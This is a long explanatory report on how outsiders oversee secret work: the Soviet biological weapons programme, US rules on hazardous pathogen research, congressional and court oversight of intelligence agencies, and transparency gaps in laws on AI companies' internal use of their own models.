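Everyone involved in the Livermore dispute at least knew the programme existed. Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that officially did civilian pharmaceutical work, hid its real purpose from foreign governments and most Soviet citizens.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet government decided to establish a large one. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, bans developing and producing these weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

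Soviet officials built up Biopreparat from the mid-1970s. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under Biopreparat's name or under cover of the health ministry, the agriculture ministry and the Academy of Sciences. Five more sites belonged openly to the military. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on defence against disease, and a laboratory that studies a pathogen to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon.

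### What Sverdlovsk revealed

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report that October. American analysts went back to satellite pictures from the spring and noticed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site in the city. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the CIA at first thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons accident, but within about a year considered an accident the most logical explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and would not let investigators visit.

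The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical. Most of the reports from Soviet doctors were second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge Meselson had helped to discredit. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

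Meselson discovered he was wrong when he was able to lead teams to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. They studied autopsy material and traced where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military site, and concluded that the anthrax had escaped from it. A treaty inspector with a right of entry might have reached this conclusion in 1979.

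Even a proper investigation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak might not have exposed Biopreparat. As some scientists pointed out, an accident at one military site could have come from permitted defensive research. The outbreak made Soviet military research on anthrax what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because foreigners now had a place and a date to ask about, but they still had no reason to ask about Biopreparat's dozens of civilian institutes.

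### Defectors, visits and denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of those institutes, gave them a reason when he defected to Britain in October 1989. He told British officials how large the system was, and they told the Americans. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992.

In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, David Hoffman (2010) uses Kremlin papers he obtained to show how Soviet officials responded to Pasechnik's disclosures. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials, and the foreign ministry backed down within a day. In May the British and American ambassadors protested formally. The next day Lev Zaikov, who supervised the arms industry,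 sent Gorbachev a history of the programme that left out a good deal. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to their president as well as to the world, although he finds Gorbachev's earlier role unclear.

When Alibekov delivered the official answer to the protest, Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, said that "none of what is written here is true", according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Karpov knew enough to object, but his ministry had just lost a dispute with the military over a much smaller disclosure.

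After months of negotiation, British and American experts visited parts of the complex in January 1991. They had no inspectors living at the sites, and the negotiations had given their hosts plenty of time to prepare. They left more suspicious than when they arrived, but Soviet officials continued to deny everything.

The denials stopped for a while under Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, including the one about Sverdlovsk, where Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in 1979. He said the KGB and the military had deceived him too. He had believed an order to scrap the work at Sverdlovsk, but officials had moved it elsewhere. In April he promised that Russia would comply with the treaty.

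That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit non-military biological sites without restriction. The three governments left military sites to working groups, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament, the British government reported visits to five non-military sites by January 1994, though a later answer there gave the number as four. The military sites never opened in the same way. By 1998 a Russian general was again denying that the base had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In 2012 the programme's most important facilities were still closed to outsiders, and Russia had made it a crime to disclose information about the programme, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

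To repair the treaty, its members set up a group of experts in 1991, which identified 21 possible ways to check compliance, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts to Identify and Examine Potential Verification* (1993). Governments then negotiated an inspection agreement until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. The Soviet case partly supports the first objection, since the visitors of 1991 came home with suspicions but no proof. But they had learned more than Western governments could from satellites, and they had no power to return unannounced. Dando and Whitby (2025) think an effective treaty would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but see little chance of that soon.

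### Who checks hazardous biological research in the United States?

American research on dangerous pathogens is mostly civilian, and scientists publish much of it. The federal government controls it partly through law and partly through grant conditions.

US law regulates several dozen pathogens and toxins known as select agents. Anyone who keeps one must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, accept security checks and admit inspectors. Private companies have the same duties as universities. The rules don't cover pathogens that are not on the list, such as the ordinary virus that causes Covid-19.

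Most other controls depend on federal money. An institution that receives support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research involving genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee reviews all such research there, even if a company or charity pays for it. Its members usually understand the science, but many are colleagues of the people whose projects they review.

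Extra rules apply to experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2014 the government paused funding for some of this work on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. From 2017 the health department reviewed certain proposals before funding them. Its test was whether scientists could "reasonably anticipate" creating a more dangerous pathogen with the potential to cause a pandemic. In January 2023 the GAO criticised the department for not defining that phrase, which left funding officials to decide for themselves which proposals needed review.

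A broader policy, published in May 2024, asked researchers to identify risky projects. A committee at their institution would then check the assessment and draft safeguards, which the funding agency would have to approve. The most dangerous proposals would also go through a department-level review. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding.

A laboratory that takes no federal money and keeps no select agents falls outside nearly all of this oversight, unless a state or city has its own rules. The source of the money can matter even at a university. In 2022 a Boston University team reported an experiment that combined parts of two strains of the Covid virus. NIH officials complained that the team had not told them beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself, and that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved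 it. The city's approval process applied regardless of who paid, a check the federal government lacked.

In December 2022, a city code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found a private laboratory, with mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious agents. The business, which sold medical test kits, had no city licence. Nobody had been reviewing the laboratory, and the federal system for reviewing research had given no one a reason to visit.

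### The May 2025 order

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that called for the policy to be revised or replaced. The order covered "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread and could have serious consequences for society. It directed agencies to stop funding such research in China, Iran and other countries that lack adequate oversight. Within the United States, it suspended federal funding for this research until a new policy was ready.

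The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy, which was to include more independent oversight, audits and clearer definitions. Penalties under the order could include losing access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials also had 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal funding, and were told to propose legislation wherever the government lacked authority. The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 with no replacement policy. That autumn, institutions had to obey a suspension without a settled definition of the work the White House wanted to stop, and the 2024 policy they had was one the White House had already decided to change.

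Researchers had complained for years, with some evidence, that broad rules stop useful work. The 2014 pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. Scientists had argued that some of the MERS work was necessary for testing drugs and vaccines. If almost half the projects deserved an exception, the original category was probably too wide. Under the 2025 order, the NIH suspended dozens more projects, including studies of tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. To learn why tuberculosis drugs fail, scientists have to study bacteria that resist them. A rule about drug resistance can therefore restrict ordinary medical research that nobody expects to start a pandemic.

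This complaint is stronger when it is about definitions than when it is about outside review. The scientists who make it could lose grants, and the government often depends on the same scientists to judge which experiments are dangerous, much as it depended on Livermore to judge the X-ray laser. People who live near a laboratory also bear some of the risk and rarely have any say. But reviewers who must read hundreds of harmless proposals will have less time for the few dangerous ones, so a broad rule can make oversight worse as well as slower.

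Tighter grant conditions also do nothing about laboratories like the one in Reedley. They add work for institutions that already report their research, and they may encourage a scientist with a risky project and a rich backer to forgo federal money. Extending binding rules to private laboratories would probably require an act of Congress.

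## How well are intelligence agencies overseen?

Congress put binding rules on the intelligence agencies half a century ago, after a scandal. Until then, Congress had left oversight to small subcommittees of the armed services committees, whose members generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next year both chambers opened investigations, led by Senator Frank Church of Idaho and Representative Otis Pike of New York.

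### What the Church Committee found

Church's investigators found programmes that had run for decades under presidents of both parties. Three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945, and by the 1970s analysts were reading about 150,000 a month. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous note that he took as encouragement to kill himself. The committee also found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro. It could not establish whether any president had approved them, because officials had spoken indirectly so that a president could plausibly deny knowing.

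These findings are well supported because they came mostly from the agencies' own files and sworn testimony. Church called the agencies' freedom from congressional oversight "a basic reason for the failures, inefficiencies and misdeeds of the past". The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Over the next thirty years Congress added a court, inspectors general and a privacy board.

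### Who learns what, and when

| Overseer | What it learns, and when | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Secret programmes and budgets; covert action, normally in advance; illegal activity and major failures, once agencies report them | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, authorise or cut spending |
| "Gang of Eight" (party leaders in both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee) | The most sensitive covert actions, normally in advance | Object in private |
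| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The government's surveillance applications, before it rules on them | Refuse, demand changes, set conditions |
| Inspectors general | Agency files and staff complaints, mostly after the event | Investigate, report to the agency's head and Congress, refer possible crimes to prosecutors |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, mostly after they begin | Advise and publish reports |

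Congress's intelligence committees get most of their information from the agencies. A 1980 law allows a president to delay telling them about an urgent covert action, as long as he informs them "in a timely fashion". President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986 and directed the CIA not to inform Congress, which learned of them ten months later from a Lebanese magazine. Congress concluded that the CIA was too reluctant to examine itself, and in 1989 gave it an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

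Members of the Gang of Eight usually can't consult their staff about what they hear. The Bush administration used similarly restricted briefings for a warrantless NSA surveillance programme. In July 2003 Senator Rockefeller, then vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope but could do little else, because asking for help would have revealed the programme. Since 2010 the president has had to give the other committee members a general description of any covert action he has disclosed only to the eight.

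The surveillance court sees more detail. The chief justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts. To watch someone inside the United States, the government normally has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Usually no lawyer argues against the government's application. Critics often cite the court's high approval rate, since it refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012.

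That rate is weak evidence that the court approves whatever it receives, because applications can be corrected or withdrawn before a judge rules. Government lawyers first submit a draft, the court's staff tell them what is missing, and the lawyers then revise or withdraw it. Judge Reggie Walton, who then presided over the court, reported that in three months of 2013 the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of applications.

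Judges can't weigh facts that the government leaves out of its applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four, relying on what the FBI told them, whereas the inspector general could check the applications against the FBI's files.

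### The bulk collection of telephone records

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved an order requiring telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of their customers' calls. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not the conversation. The NSA had been collecting them since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. The Patriot Act allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the court accepted that millions of innocent people's records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. No judge wrote an opinion explaining this reasoning until August 2013.

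The court allowed analysts to look up a number only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a link with terrorism. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that test. Walton wrote that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the NSA ask the court before searching. Before the lawyers' disclosure, judges had renewed the order for almost three years on the basis of inaccurate descriptions.

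The intelligence and judiciary committees in Congress knew about the programme. The administration wrote classified papers about it in 2009 and 2011, for all members to read in a secure room before they voted on renewing the law. The House Intelligence Committee didn't pass on the 2011 invitation to read the paper, and later said it had held briefings instead. Many members first elected in 2010 therefore voted to renew the law without having seen either paper.

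Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but would not reveal the interpretation. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but kept quiet. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in debate, but the Senate can punish a member who reveals secrets.

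The public found out that June, when the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. In January 2014 a majority of the privacy board concluded that the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. The board had found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that the Act did not authorise the programme. The next month Congress ended bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. It also told the surveillance court to bring in independent lawyers for novel cases, and required the government to publish or summarise the court's important opinions. In 2019 the NSA gave up the narrower programme that had replaced bulk collection. According to the privacy board, that programme had cost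 $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

The court and the committees had known about bulk collection for seven years, so ignorance only partly explains their failure. They considered the legal question in private, where hardly anyone argued against the government, and accepted an interpretation that was rejected within two years of public argument.

### The Senate's report on CIA interrogation

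After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. Interrogators kept some of them awake for days and waterboarded others, pouring water over a prisoner's face so that he began to drown. The agency began briefing the intelligence committees' leaders in September 2002. Other members first heard of the methods in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced the programme publicly. Nancy Pelosi, who attended the first House briefing, later said officials had not told her they were already using waterboarding. The CIA's record of the briefing indicates that they did tell her, and nobody has produced a transcript to settle the matter.

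CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations in 2005. When the press revealed this two years later, the agency offered the Senate committee written records instead. What the staff read in them led the committee to vote 14 to 1 in March 2009 for a full investigation. The investigators eventually had more than six million pages of CIA documents, but they did not interview CIA officers, who were at risk of prosecution because the Justice Department had widened a criminal inquiry. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the investigation over this. The lack of interviews weakens the report, though the investigators had records of interviews that the CIA's inspector general had conducted earlier.

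In December 2012 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted nine to six to approve a report of about 6,700 pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation program. Two years later it published a summary of about 500 pages. The investigators counted at least 119 prisoners, of whom at least 26 had not met the CIA's own standard for detention. They also checked 20 cases that the CIA had often cited as successes for harsh interrogation, and found its account fundamentally wrong in each. In some cases the prisoner had given the information before the harsh treatment began, and in others it had come from another source.

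The CIA admitted serious management failures but maintained that these prisoners had supplied valuable intelligence. Its director, John Brennan, said nobody could know whether the harsh methods had produced it. That was a large concession, because the CIA had told the Justice Department for years that the methods were necessary.

The investigators had to work in a building that the CIA leased, on a computer network that it controlled. They found an internal CIA review among the documents. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairwoman, it supported some of their main conclusions. CIA employees suspected that the committee's staff had obtained the review improperly, and in January 2014 they searched the part of the network reserved for the committee. A CIA lawyer also referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

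The CIA's inspector general concluded that five employees had gained improper access to the committee's files and that the referral was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein, but a panel he appointed recommended no punishment, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed who could look at what. The Justice Department prosecuted no one on either side.

The committee began its investigation with subpoena power and support from both parties, but it depended on the CIA for documents and computers. It got the facts, and in 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in a public Army manual. But President Obama had ended the CIA programme in January 2009, before the investigation started. The criminal inquiry into the treatment of prisoners closed in 2012 without charges, and the full report is still secret.

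### Should fewer people know?

Intelligence officials argue that each additional briefing puts sources at risk. In January 1980 the CIA and the Canadian government smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran on false Canadian passports, and the Carter administration told Congress only afterwards. A leak might have got the diplomats killed, and members of Congress could have added little to the plan. Foreign governments and informants may also stop helping if they expect word of their help to spread in Washington.

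Overseers have leaked secrets. The House voted in January 1976 to keep the Pike committee's report secret, but the *Village Voice* printed much of it within weeks. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's longtime head of security, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

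Agency employees have done far more damage than legislators by revealing secrets. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, betrayed at least ten agents whom the Soviet Union then executed. Torricelli's disclosure also concerned a matter the CIA had failed to report properly to the committees. Briefing only a few legislators makes sense when the secret is an informant's name or a rescue that will be over in days. It is much harder to justify for the legal basis of a programme that copies millions of people's telephone records for years, since a point of law can be explained without identifying any source.

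Norway gives people outside parliament access to intelligence files. Its EOS Committee began work in 1996, as an official inquiry was revealing that the security police had illegally watched left-wing Norwegians. Parliament elects the seven members, who cannot be sitting legislators. They visit the services and search their archives and computers directly, so they rely less on briefings than American legislators do. In 2019 they reported that the police security service had unlawfully collected information about airline passengers. However, they can't order a service to stop. Norway's services are also tiny compared with the NSA, and seven part-time members could inspect only a small fraction of the American system.

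### Watchdogs dismissed since January 2025

The nearest American equivalent is the privacy board, whose five members also come from outside the legislature. President Trump removed two of its Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, in early 2025. The Democratic chairwoman also left, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum of three, but its staff could continue existing ones.

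In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had rebuked the NSA in 2009, ruled for the two members in their lawsuit. He found that removal at will conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July an appeals court put his order on hold. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the judges wrote that the statute contains no limit on removal. They refused to infer one because the board only analyses and advises, and does not decide cases.

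The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC. At a hearing in November 2026, the members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent to protect them from firing when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Even explicit protection from removal might not have been enough. In October the Supreme Court left in place a decision that denied members of the National Labor Relations Board their explicit protection because that agency has substantial executive power (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*). The privacy board's members can argue that giving advice is not executive power, but their statute doesn't explicitly protect them.

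In April 2026 the board's staff published a report on Section 702, the surveillance law then up for renewal. The report largely praised the programme, but civil liberties groups questioned the report's value because the board had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff may have been right about the programme, but in 2023, when the board had five members, a majority recommended that a court approve searches for Americans' messages. Williams dissented, and by 2026 the members who might have repeated the recommendation were no longer on the board.

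Trump also dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025, citing "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. They included Robert Storch at the Defense Department. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but Trump gave Congress neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", as Government Executive (2025) reported. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. Even when a president obeys the rule, therefore, Congress gets a warning but cannot stop the dismissal.

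The inspectors general of the CIA and of the intelligence agencies as a whole had already announced that they were leaving, according to POGO. Christopher Fox, who became inspector general for the agencies as a whole in October 2025, had just been a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, whose office he now had to investigate. Mark Greenblatt, one of the inspectors general Trump had dismissed, objected to this in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*. He was also troubled that Gabbard had placed another adviser in the inspector general's office in May 2025.

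Fox's office received 1,177 new contacts from October 2025 to March 2026, according to the IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). That suggests people still bring it complaints, but it doesn't show whether Fox would pursue a case that embarrassed his former employer. In June 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a closed hearing on the office's effectiveness.

### Surveillance under an expired law

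Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let agencies order American telephone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. In their *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee called it the "most overseen" method of collecting foreign intelligence. The surveillance court approves general rules for up to a year at a time, and the agencies choose the targets. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

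The agencies also collect messages between these targets and Americans, and the FBI can search for an American's messages without a warrant. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Wyden and legislators from both parties want a court to approve these searches. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported that Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that agents should not need a separate warrant for information the government had already collected.

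On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection but objected to some of the search filters. The filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that a 2024 law requires, according to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. If analysts left no record of such searches, the official count of them may be too low. Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.9% and did not mention the court's objections.

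The administration had until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. By early December it had not published the opinion, although the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for it by mid-May. The court found this problem, and Wyden was able to warn colleagues about it in April, but the officials who must publish the court's rulings work for the administration, which the rulings may embarrass.

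Congress wrote an expiry date into Section 702 and has made most of its changes to the law when renewing it. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted 235 to 191 in April 2026 to renew the law for three years but attached a ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate refused to take up the bill in June. The House then rejected a short extension, which Democrats opposed because Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official, acting director of national intelligence. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

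Collection continued because the law keeps existing orders valid until they expire, which will be on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Jay Clayton, who became intelligence director in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, though he worried that companies might stop complying. Six days before the law expired, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees had asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

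The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Wyden opposes renewing it without major changes and says he has never felt so close to real reform. If Congress passes nothing by 17 March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court's eleven judges could not review 350,000 applications a year, so most collection under the law would have to stop.

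## What can outsiders see inside AI companies?

Intelligence agencies must at least tell two committees of Congress about their secret programmes. No committee of Congress has a similar right to hear from AI companies, which do much of their most important work before they release anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, finished training three new models between July and October 2026. It had released none of them by early November, when outside researchers described them, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

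Internal deployment means using an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies will always use their most advanced systems internally first. A company gains most by having these systems do the work of its scarce and expensive AI researchers, because each improvement helps it build the next system. Stix and colleagues think this could eventually lead companies to keep their best systems for themselves.

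An internal model may also be riskier than the version on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that employees often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model change experimental code, start training runs or direct other models on its servers, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

When a company releases a product, outsiders can expose its problems. Customers complain, academics run tests, journalists report failures and competitors look for weaknesses. When nobody outside uses a model, only employees can report problems, and they share an employer and often own some of its stock. Kwon and Casper add that the public has an interest in internal models even if everything a company sells is safe, because how the company uses those models helps determine what it will sell next.

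### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared four measures as they stood in January 2026: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice, and a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in Congress. They found that internal models could escape all four because the scope was unclear, assessments captured only one moment, and regulators lacked information.

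The scope is unclear because it is hard to tell when research turns into use. California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Engineers might try out a model and depend on it a few months later without anyone deciding to deploy it. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt that a company could use this exemption for commercial development, but nobody has tested this. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on unsafe deployment cannot apply to a model used only internally.

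Legislators have also tended to treat models as finished products, like cars or medicines. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be able to do far more, but the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. Both states require reports on internal use every three months. Anthropic finished a new model every month or two in mid-2026, so a quarterly summary could easily describe a model that its staff had already replaced.

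Regulators' lack of information is probably the most serious problem. Under the federal bill, the Energy Department could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). But it would first have to know that the company had a model powerful enough for the law to cover, and a company that had released nothing might give no sign of having one. New York makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. In Pozen's terms, the existence of unreleased models is a shallow secret, since everyone in the industry expects them, but a dangerous ability that only one company has noticed could be a deep secret.

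These gaps are hard to close. A company that uses a model to help design its successor is doing research and relying on the model at the same time. Kwon and Casper accept that a broad definition could burden ordinary experiments, a complaint scientists made about American rules on dangerous pathogens. But regulators in other industries show that earlier scrutiny is possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before they test a new drug on people.

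### What companies have to report

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports on internal use | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies, if they develop or operate models in New York | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
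| What they report | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A high-level safety framework; a detailed report once a model is on the market |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | When the model or its risks change materially |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
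| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Varies with severity |
| Independent verification | None | None | The Commission can request documents and evaluate models |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law's text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies send their reports on internal use to the state's emergency services office, which normally handles fires and earthquakes.

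The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. But officials receive summaries without the test results behind them, so they would struggle to recognise a false one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to file these summaries. California's public records law doesn't cover the summaries, so journalists and academics can't check them either.

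New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, then agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul to model it on California's law. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

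The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and request access to a model to evaluate it. What the Commission learns about models that never go on sale is less clear. Kwon and Casper write that it gets only the high-level framework for these, because the detailed report is due when a company places a model on the market. But they also cite a passage in the Act's preamble that treats a model as placed on the market once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If that includes internal systems, companies may also owe the detailed report for models they use only internally.

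President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. California has kept adding to its rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that in November 2026 state officials proposed safety standards and continuing oversight of developers to fill what they called a federal "gap".

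### Who does the verifying?

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. So far California has trusted companies much more than it has checked their claims. The report calls for more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

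In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. They set independence standards and make auditors register with the state from 2029, but they do not require any AI company to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that hires one may find it easier to defend itself in court if its system causes harm. Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

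Finding competent verifiers may be harder than writing standards for them. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Fulco made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons in 1989, when most of the experts who could have judged the laboratories had trained at them.

Verification is easier once a company has released a model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't necessary in this case. The group could make the accusation because both the framework and OpenAI's description of the model were public.

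### What METR learned at Anthropic

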